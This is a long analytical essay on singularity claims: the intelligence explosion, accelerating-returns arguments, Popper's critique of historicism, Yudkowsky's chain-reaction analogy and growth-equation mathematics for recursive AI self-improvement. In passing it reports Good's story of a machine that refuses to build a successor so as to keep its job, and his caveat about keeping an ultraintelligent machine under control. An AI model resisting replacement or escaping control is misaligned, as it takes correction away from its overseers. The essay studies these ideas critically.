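# Does a technological singularity need a law of growth, and which quantity could drive it?

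## What a singularity claim says

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that comes when technology changes faster than people can follow. The word has been used in this sense since the 1950s. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not explain how this would come about. Later writers did, but they used the term in different ways. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings and identifies three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon of prediction, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. A page on the forum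 LessWrong credits much the same division to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and associates accelerating change with Ray Kurzweil, the horizon with Vernor Vinge, and the explosion with I. J. Good.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

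That is nearly the whole argument, and it takes up one paragraph. Good describes a mechanism in which the product of the design work is a better designer. He gives no growth rate, equation or unit of intelligence, and he does not appeal to a record of past progress. The nearest he comes to a number is a guess that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. He also considers one way the process could stall, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

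Good's "explosion" depends on an assumption he does not argue for, that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Suppose that each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before: 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Every machine outdoes its designer and the series never ends, but no machine ever reaches 2. Much of the later argument is about whether the gains would shrink in this way.

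Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's runaway but concluded that it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is why he called it a singularity. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by any of four routes: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology. He thought such minds would make progress much faster, and might well create still more intelligent minds in even less time. He cited as evidence his fellow science fiction writers, who had once set their wonders millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.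 He thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind, which alone would bring more technical riches than anyone could properly absorb.

Vinge uses the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades mainly to date the event. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway.

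With the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did much to make the word popular, the curve itself becomes the argument. His Singularity is a period, during which technological change will be so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already complained that people widely misunderstand the future, which earlier generations had expected to be much like their own present; his "law" is that each stage of an evolutionary process, technology included, supplies the methods for building the next, so that progress speeds up. *Reinventing humanity*, an article of his, contains the best-known figures. The rate at which new technological paradigms arrive doubles every decade, by his models, so that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000,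 while the twenty-first will bring something on the order of 20,000. (The sum is loose. A rate that climbs smoothly and doubles every ten years comes to about 15,000 such years over a century. One gets 20,000 by counting each decade at the rate on which it ends.)

One of these three claims can hold while another fails. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence starts far below the human level, rises by the same amount every year, and eventually passes the human level. That would produce Vinge's superhuman minds without accelerating change. Computing power could also double every two years for a century without any machine designing another, which would be accelerating change without Good's loop. Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about what anyone can know of the future beyond the singularity. Kurzweil extends his curve past the date at which Vinge expects models to fail. In *Response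 to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he grants that it is hard to see past the event but insists that people can still make meaningful statements about what follows.

### A quantity, its acceleration and a break

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad offers a form that fits all of these authors' claims. He takes it from Amnon Eden and colleagues, who edited a volume of essays on the subject. In this form, a *singularity claim* is the claim that a named quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a discontinuity in human history. Most of the authors also expect the quantity's growth to feed back into itself, and a quantity proposed for this role is a *candidate variable*.

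Writers differ most in how they fill the first blank. Good writes "intelligence", without a unit. In an earlier version of his argument, Good (1962) had expected "an explosive development in science", which is a different quantity, since a society could produce much more science without any one mind in it becoming cleverer. Vinge says that intelligence will drive progress but doesn't specify what to measure. Kurzweil uses the rate of paradigm shifts and also, according to the list that Eden (2016) compiled in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Eden also lists measures of economic growth, used by the economist Robin Hanson; the total output of goods and services, used by the futurist Alvin Toffler; and the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, used by the physicist Eric Chaisson.

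Chaisson accepts only part of the form. He agrees that his quantity has been accelerating, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes, and that minds beyond ours may be the next step. But he denies that this step would be a break, arguing that on a cosmic scale there is no reason to think it any more important than earlier ones. He therefore makes no singularity claim. Eden would make the form stricter. He concluded that careful accounts of the singularity all involve superintelligence as well, in machines or in enhanced human beings, and explained that his earlier definition had left it out only because it seemed implied. The looser form is more useful for comparing candidate variables, because it does not assume that intelligence must be among them.

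Thorstad picks the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity that grows, through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines might come near the human level, and questions the growth instead. He notes that the acceleration has to last, since most advocates want it to continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two such advocates, set the minimum at two to three orders, or a hundredfold to a thousandfold. It is far from obvious what a thousandfold rise in intelligence would be, unlike a thousandfold rise in computations per second, but the figure still shows how much the choice of growth curve matters.

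### Four kinds of growth

The table follows four hypothetical quantities. Each starts at 1 and is at or very close to 2 by year 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no value | 3.9 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | no value | 24 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |

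Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time, here 0.1 a year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at fixed intervals, here every ten years. Exponential growth is ordinary and can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

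Logistic growth, or an S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, which is 100 in the table. Sandberg mentions one reason to expect it in technology, which is that the universe may hold only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones get harder to find as others are discovered. For the first twenty years the logistic and exponential columns are too close to tell apart with ordinary, noisy data, but by year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven.

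In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, the first takes ten years, the second takes five, and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. These intervals add up to twenty years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year 20, and the formula has no value from then on. This is a *finite-time singularity*, and it occurs whenever the rate of change is proportional to the quantity raised to a power greater than one.

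Growth can also outrun every exponential without reaching a finite-time singularity. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), thinks people have neglected this possibility. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes half of that, the third a third of that, the fourth a quarter of that, and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. *Super-exponential growth* means growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, with or without a finite-time singularity.

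Whether these curves accelerate depends on what "growth rate" means, and Thorstad distinguishes two meanings. The usual one is relative growth, the percentage change, by which going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. The less common one is absolute growth, the amount added, by which going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. The exponential quantity in the table gains 1 in its first decade, 2 in its second and 4 in its third, so it accelerates in the absolute sense, but not in the relative sense, because it gains 100% every decade. The hyperbolic quantity accelerates in both senses. It grows at 5% a year at the start, 10% a year in year 10 and 100% a year in year 19.

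An author can therefore write "accelerating growth" and mean only exponential growth, such as that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate. Thorstad compares how long a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take under different kinds of growth. At 2% a year it would take almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it would take twenty. On the hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad concludes from the exponential cases that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. That seems right for the 2% case but is less clear for the twenty-year case, because most people would count a thousandfold rise in machine intelligence within one generation as a break in history, even if it looked nothing like the last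 few weeks of Bostrom's model.

### The formula and the event

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of "singularity" but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He allows one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the end of a collapsing universe. Sandberg also complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss it as unphysical. A model with a finite-time singularity may fit a real process well for a long time, then stop applying because something it leaves out becomes dominant near the critical date. On that reading, the infinity in the formula is a sign that the process is about to change its character.

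Felten, a sceptic, argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second claim in a comment on the post. He wrote that human population growth rose over the long run from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that almost every measure of human output shows the same pattern. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise for ever, but he argued that if they rose to 10% or 100% a year before reaching some limit, most people would call that a singularity. This is a better test than infinite growth, because a finite rise in growth rates could happen and statisticians could observe it.

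A plain exponential raises a different difficulty because, as Kevin Kelly pointed out on his site The Technium, no point on it is special. Kurzweil has written of a "knee of the curve" beyond which growth turns explosive, but the knee's position depends on the chart's scale, and stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier date. Kurzweil concedes that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, but replies that infinity is beside the point because his singularity is a historical metaphor borrowed from the event horizon of a black hole. Eden also traces the term to black holes. A hyperbolic model contains a specific date, whereas a break on an exponential has to come from a threshold outside the curve, such as the level of human intelligence or the speed at which people can adapt. Kurzweil therefore needs a separate argument that crossing such a threshold would matter so much.

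Good describes a feedback mechanism but no regularity, while Kurzweil describes a regularity and calls it a law. Whether it is a law matters because a trend, which is a pattern in past data, may stop when the conditions behind it change. A *lawlike* regularity justifies predictions beyond the data and implies what would happen if those conditions changed. Does a singularity claim need such a law, or is a feedback loop enough? If it needs one, which quantity should the law describe: computing power, population and economic output, intelligence, the efficiency of AI research, or the scores researchers use to measure what AI systems can do?

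## Whether predicting a runaway requires a law

Singularity claims differ in strength, and the stronger ones need more support. The weakest is that a runaway is possible. A stronger claim is that one will follow once certain conditions hold, for instance once machines can do the work of the engineers who design them. The strongest is that it will come at about a given date. Writers easily move from one claim to another. Good, for example, described a mechanism that gives us a reason to think an explosion is possible, but he called the explosion unquestionable.

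Showing that a runaway is possible requires only describing a feedback mechanism that nothing known rules out. The conditional claim, that a runaway will follow if certain conditions are met, also requires a regularity about returns, meaning how much improvement a given amount of design work produces. That regularity must hold from the point where the feedback loop starts to the level that counts as a break in history. If returns were excellent up to the human level and poor just above it, the loop would stall even though the conditions were met. To predict a date, the forecaster also needs values for the returns and the length of each round, needs to know when the conditions will be met, and must assume that none of these numbers will drift in the meantime. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 was a claim of this kind.

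### Trends and laws

Kurzweil thinks history supplies the regularity. The philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked this kind of argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where his targets included Marx and John Stuart Mill. He used "historicism" for the belief that history has laws of development that can be used to forecast its course. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes the central passages, which use the example of a broken thread. To explain why the thread broke, one needs a law (threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound) and an initial condition (someone hung two pounds on this thread). The law also covers cases that never happened, such as hanging half a pound on the same thread.

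A trend does not cover such cases, because it depends on the conditions behind it. Popper remarked that we should hardly expect Marx's trend towards an accumulation of means of production to persist in a population that was shrinking fast. He thought the historicist's central mistake was to treat such trends as unconditional, out of an inability to imagine the circumstances in which a favourite trend would disappear. A formula published in 1960, which predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, failed for this sort of reason. Popper added that human history is a single process, so a law about it cannot be tested on new instances. He compared this to watching a single caterpillar grow, which would not let us foresee that it will become a butterfly, however carefully we watched.

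Computing power kept growing through several quite different kinds of hardware, so a defender of Kurzweil could argue that he is generalizing from more than one case. The extra cases do make the trend broader, but human engineers working for a growing market developed all of that hardware. The cases therefore don't show what would happen under other conditions, and a singularity would by definition involve other conditions.

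Popper wanted science to look for laws with an unlimited range of validity, which may still be too high a standard. Mark Silcox (2021), in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, objected that it begs the question against sciences whose laws hold only within a restricted range or with other things equal. The philosopher James Woodward offers a more usable standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argues that a regularity has explanatory force if it holds under some range of interventions, even if it doesn't hold everywhere. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. Doubling the weight on a spring does double its stretch, at least until the spring deforms, and part of studying such a relation is finding those limits.

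A curve of computing power against calendar year does badly on this test because nobody can change the year. A relation between research effort and progress does better, because one can hire twice as many researchers, or give them faster tools, and see whether progress responds as the relation implies. The conditional claim depends on a relation of this second kind holding far beyond the range of interventions tried so far.

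### What early data leave open

A quantity A that starts at 1 could grow with or without a ceiling. Without one, it grows exponentially at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year (dA/dt = 0.5A), which multiplies it by about 1.65 every year. With a ceiling of 1,000, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room that remains, so dA/dt = 0.5A(1 − A/1,000) and A follows an S-curve.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Shortfall |
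|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 148 | 129 | 13% |
| 15 | 1,808 | 644 | 64% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 957 | 96% |

The two differ by 1% at year 5, and by year 20 one is 23 times the other. The shortfall is almost exactly the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. So if measurements are accurate to about 5%, they won't show any sign of the ceiling until the quantity is about a twentieth of the way there. Before that, the data fit this ceiling, any higher ceiling, or no ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis objects that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. He could be right even if every point on Kurzweil's charts fits an exponential.

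An error about the ceiling affects the predicted final size much more than the predicted date of the slowdown. With a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity reaches half its ceiling after 13.8 years, and with a ceiling of 10,000, it does so after 18.4. A tenfold error about the ceiling therefore makes the predicted size wrong by a factor of ten, but the predicted date wrong by less than five years. Growth with a ceiling isn't necessarily harmless, either. Even with the ceiling of 1,000, the quantity rises almost a thousandfold by year 20, which is as much as some advocates require for a singularity.

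At year 5, knowing the mechanism might settle the matter, but fitting the curve more carefully would not. A biologist growing bacteria in a flask can work out the maximum population on the first day from the weight of the sugar rather than from the growth curve, because a gram of sugar feeds only so many cells.

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how general the difficulty is. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet nobody expects the ones examined after that date to be blue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, so something else must determine which regularity people may project into the future. Goodman's answer was that we project entrenched predicates, which are those with a record of use in past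 projections.

Entrenchment gives no similar reason to dismiss a ceiling on growth as contrived. The S-curve is about as well established as the exponential, and biologists have projected it for all sorts of populations. Someone who extends an exponential is choosing between two respectable hypotheses, and needs a reason that the early data cannot provide.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Popper had a second argument, about knowledge in particular. As Silcox sets it out, the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history, and there can be no theoretical history corresponding to theoretical physics. The argument depends on the second premise, which Popper believed he could prove by logic. If we knew today which theories would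 occur to us in a month, they would already have occurred to us, so we would not have predicted them. We also cannot predict the evidence that will lead people to accept a new theory, because any evidence that present knowledge can predict confirms the theories we have and gives no reason to change them.

Silcox argues that someone could predict a discovery without understanding it. Popper had imagined a forecaster who foresees the black shapes that a writer will put on white paper, and their effect on history. He objected that anyone who could describe the shapes could write them down now. Silcox considers this objection plainly invalid, because one can identify an event as the cause of later ones without grasping its content. For example, it may not matter what a general yells before a bayonet charge, as long as he yells it loudly. Silcox points out that writers on the singularity make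 this sort of prediction when they expect machines to think in ways that people cannot follow and expect this to change history.

Silcox seems right about this, but Popper's proof also fails to rule out singularity claims for a simpler reason. The proof concerns the content of discoveries, whereas a singularity claim usually concerns their number or pace. One can forecast roughly how many patents an office will grant next year without knowing any of the inventions. Popper also limited the argument himself. In a preface that the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he wrote that it allows social theories to predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. It rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence what they predict.

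If a machine that can do an engineer's job requires an idea nobody has had, then predicting when the runaway will happen requires predicting when someone will have that idea. A patent count isn't enough for this. The prediction would need a regularity that connects research effort to this particular discovery. Forecasters of the singularity often avoid the problem by assuming that enough computing power will make the idea unnecessary. That may be true, but it is a further claim about how minds work.

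Popper distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. A prophecy is a forecast of an event that no one can prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction is a forecast of what will happen if people take certain steps, for instance that a shelter built in a certain way will withstand the typhoon. In the abstract of his chapter, Silcox places speculation about the singularity in a border zone between the two, because people see the event as both a product of human ingenuity and a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. The conditional claim has the form of a technological prediction because it describes what a certain kind of machine would do if engineers built it, and they can decide against building it. Predicting a date that is supposed to hold whatever anyone decides is prophecy. Silcox considers Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns perhaps no more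 than a guess at the outcome of a rather indeterminate process. Kurzweil points to many technologies that develop at an accelerating rate, but Silcox finds no account of how they would add up to growth in what we now call intelligence.

### Foreseeing a chain reaction

People have predicted a runaway without a historical trend to go on. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, produced in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions, is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, prevented a runaway while the team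 added the 57th layer. The team then drew one rod out six inches at a time, and at each step the neutron count climbed and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Anyone extrapolating from the pile's earlier record would have expected its output to level off again. They also couldn't have told from that record how narrow the margin was between slow and very fast growth. In the running pile k was 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k was 0.9946. Those late neutrons kept the doubling time at two minutes. Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 without them, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

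A runaway can therefore be predicted without a trend, but it is much less clear that it can be predicted without a law. Fermi had numbers for how uranium and graphite behave when neutrons strike them, and those numbers would hold in any pile. They are lawlike in the sense that Popper's thread example illustrates, since Fermi could use them to predict what would happen at layers of brick nobody had yet laid. His prediction met the requirements of the strongest claim, since it was precise to the afternoon and the inch. Yudkowsky does not claim that the study of minds has anything comparable. He writes that we have no strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or better algorithms, and that we should probably not expect predictions like Fermi's. He hopes to settle the cruder question of whether self-improving AI could "go critical" at all, and he thinks we probably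 can't know the date of an intelligence explosion.

### When the process behind the trend changes

Yudkowsky also borrows an argument from economics against relying on trends. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve abandoned that goal in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a past regularity may fail when the process behind it changes, so forecasting the effect of a change requires modeling the things that stay fixed through it. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

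Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil answered on the spot that those minds would keep the trend going, and suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He argued that the doubling time must depend on the engineers, not on calendar time. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and engineers then start to run on the computers they design, each doubling would halve the time to the next. This hyperbolic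 growth would reach infinity after 36 months.

He does not believe those figures, and he has reason not to. The calculation treats the engineers' effort as constant, although he records that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. He claims only that a trend produced by slow engineers should bend upwards when fast ones take over. This is a fair use of the Lucas critique, but the critique applies equally to anyone who expects particular numbers from the new process. If AI systems take over the research, the human record will no longer be a guide to how fast it goes, and there is not yet a record of research done by AI systems to use instead.

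Yudkowsky concludes that the historical data do not contain a single law of returns on mental effort. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, doubling worldwide in about 27 years, yet he finds it very doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Evolution, on the other hand, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He sees no contradiction, because these are facts about different processes, and a good model of how effort turns into ability would have to reproduce all of them. He proposes that each side in the debate write down its model and state which models it thinks history has already refuted. Using the past to test mechanisms in this way is more modest than extending a curve, but it can still work when conditions change.

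### Size and date without measured returns

Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, wrote that "it is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms", and thought they should be tested on cases we know a lot about. In the opening posts of the debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he picked a case that ought to have favoured the runaway. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had seen by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. He led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 they showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's foresight was remarkable and the feedback loop was real, but the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He lost most of his funding in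 the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He wrote that favourable bursts of mutual improvement among tools do occur but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in all of history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure largely to weak "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. That may well be the difference, but it is one of degree, so an observer can learn little from it until someone measures it.

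A mechanism without measured returns may predict neither the size of a runaway nor its date. The series whose gains halve every round, and which never reaches 2, illustrates the problem with size. It starts at 1, and its first gain is 0.5. If each later gain is instead 90% of the one before, the limit is 6. At 99% the limit is 51, and at 100% there is none. After two rounds the four series stand at 1.75, 1.95, 1.995 and 2. All of them fit the description "each machine designs a better one", and it would take precise measurement to tell a limit of 6 from no limit.

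Yudkowsky's best answer is that a mechanism can give bounds even where it gives no estimate. Nerve fibres carry signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he infers that physics allows minds a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. This argument uses no trend, and it makes a large speed-up credible wherever thinking limits the pace of work. It is weaker where researchers mostly wait for factories and experiments, and he himself limits it to thinking that need not wait on the outside world. It doesn't help predict the date, because it assumes the fast minds already exist. He says his model made "only vague qualitative predictions", with every contribution pointing upwards. The reply is therefore right about the date but a little too strong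 about the size.

### The charge of faith

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors were harsher in 2012. They argued that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning they hold the belief on faith. They compared it with belief in the miracles of Christianity, since both concern events that are momentous, unseen and remote in time, and concluded that the case for the singularity met the standard of neither a proof nor an empirical argument. They were criticizing the grounds for believing in the singularity, not claiming that it won't happen.

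A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noted that Bringsjord had acknowledged arguments for the singularity and set out to debunk them, and wondered whether he knew what "fideist" means. If the arguments are bad, the critic should show it, because believing something for a poor reason is a mistake but is different from believing it for no reason. Vinge also replied. He agreed that pure reasoning is useless here, but said that it is not much use anywhere outside mathematics, and that people discussing future technology usually can't get well-designed experiments either. He proposed considering a range of scenarios and watching for the symptoms that would distinguish them. He allowed that some of the people involved might be going partly on faith, and did not mind, since entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but would also miss or delay many good inventions.

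This charge goes too far when applied to everyone who takes a singularity seriously. Someone who thinks a runaway is possible can point to a mechanism, and someone who thinks it would follow under stated conditions can say which measurements would count against the idea. The charge is most nearly true of people who are confident of a particular year, though Vinge is an exception even among them, because he said in advance what the world would look like if his dates were wrong.

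## What a feedback loop must do to run away

To measure the returns on improvement, modellers usually start from the equation dA/dt = kA^p. A is any quantity that helps to increase itself, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and k is a constant that scales the speed. The *growth exponent* p determines how strongly the speed depends on A, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. At p = 0 the speed stays the same however large A becomes, so there is no feedback. Doubling A raises the speed by 41% at p = 0.5, by 100% at p = 1, and by 114% at p = 1.1.

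### Small changes in the exponent

In the table every quantity starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, so all five set off at the same speed.

| p | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |

For any p other than 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)), where t is the number of years. With p = 0.5 this is (1 + t/2)², which is 36 in year 10. With p = 1 the solution is the exponential e^t. With p = 1.1 it is 1/(1 − t/10)^10, which becomes infinite at year 10 because the bracket reaches zero. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a rule for these dates: if the exponent is (n + 1)/n, the singularity comes at t = n. An exponent of 2 therefore puts it at year 1, and 1.01 puts it at year 100. As the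 exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

The doubling times show why. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 0.67 years, and each one after that takes 6.7% less time than the one before. Intervals that keep shrinking by a fixed percentage have a finite sum, which here is ten years. With p = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the percentage growth rate falls even though the quantity gains more every year.

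After one year, the quantities with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are both within 6% of the exponential, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 10, the quantity with exponent 0.9 is less than a twentieth of the exponential, and the one with exponent 1.1 has reached its singularity. The difference takes longer to show when the exponents are closer to 1. Exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 give about 14,000 and 38,000 in year 10, less than a factor of three apart, even though only the second leads to a singularity.

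The date of the singularity is just as sensitive to p. If the quantity is growing at a relative rate g at the start, the singularity comes after 1/((p − 1)g) years, so halving p − 1 doubles the wait. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives an example in which processor performance, doubling every 18 months, stands in for the level of AI. He supposes that human engineers start a hundred times ahead, so the machines take ten years to catch up. The machines then take over the engineering, with p = 2, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. With p = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the handover, it would follow after almost 22 years, and with p = 1 it would never come. Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an illustration, and the ten years of exponential growth provide no evidence that the exponent afterwards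 is 2.

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of this equation because it needs an exponent of exactly 1. Sandberg reports an argument from growth theory that the exponential is instead the only plausible case. An exponent above 1 implies infinite knowledge at some future date, and an exponent below 1 implies zero knowledge at some past date (two years before the start for p = 0.5 in the table). Only p = 1 avoids both. Sandberg rightly objects that this assumes a simple model must hold for all time. Without that assumption, the argument is no evidence about which exponent fits the next twenty years.

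### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The knife edge comes from writing the feedback as a power of A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord drops that restriction and writes dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Since f(A) is the speed of growth at level A, a short step upwards takes a time equal to the length of the step divided by f(A). Adding up these times gives the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral converges (is finite), A has a finite-time singularity. If it diverges, A is finite on every date. The test also requires f to stay above zero all the way up, because if growth stops at some level, A never reaches the levels above it where returns are better.

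Powers greater than 1 pass this test, but some functions that grow faster than A do not. The simplest is A log A. Its relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the nth doubling takes about 1/n as long as the first, so the total time for all the doublings is infinite. The result is double-exponential growth, in which log A grows exponentially.

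Since log 1 is zero, a quantity that starts at 1 would never grow under this formula, so Moravec used A(1 + log A) instead. With k = 1 a year, A is still finite in year 10, though it has more than nine thousand digits. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity at year 1, and raising it to the power 1.1 produces one at year 10. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, and multiplying again by the logarithm of that gives a quadruple exponential. Neither has a singularity, but in each case raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces one.

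Ord suggests one way a real process could grow super-exponentially without reaching a singularity. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each researcher's output is proportional to log A because having more colleagues to learn from helps slightly. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form for much the same reason, and also because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push the process out of this narrow range. On this argument alone, super-exponential growth without a singularity would be an unusual special case.

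### Improvement in rounds

In all these equations, an improvement starts to help the moment it exists. In real feedback, each trip round the loop takes time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from one to the other. These steps are too short to notice, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough. A new AI model helps to build its successor only after its developers have trained and deployed it, which may take months.

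When improvement comes in rounds, the level after each round is the old level plus a gain that depends on it, or A + f(A). If the gain is A² and the level starts at 1, the smooth equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at year 1. With yearly rounds, the level is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, in year 5, 3,263,442. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite. The table's p = 1.1 case, which becomes infinite in year 10, reaches only about 7,900 by then if improvements arrive once a year.

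If the generation time is fixed, no choice of f can produce a singularity, however large the gains are. By any given date the loop has completed a finite number of rounds, and each round has added a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

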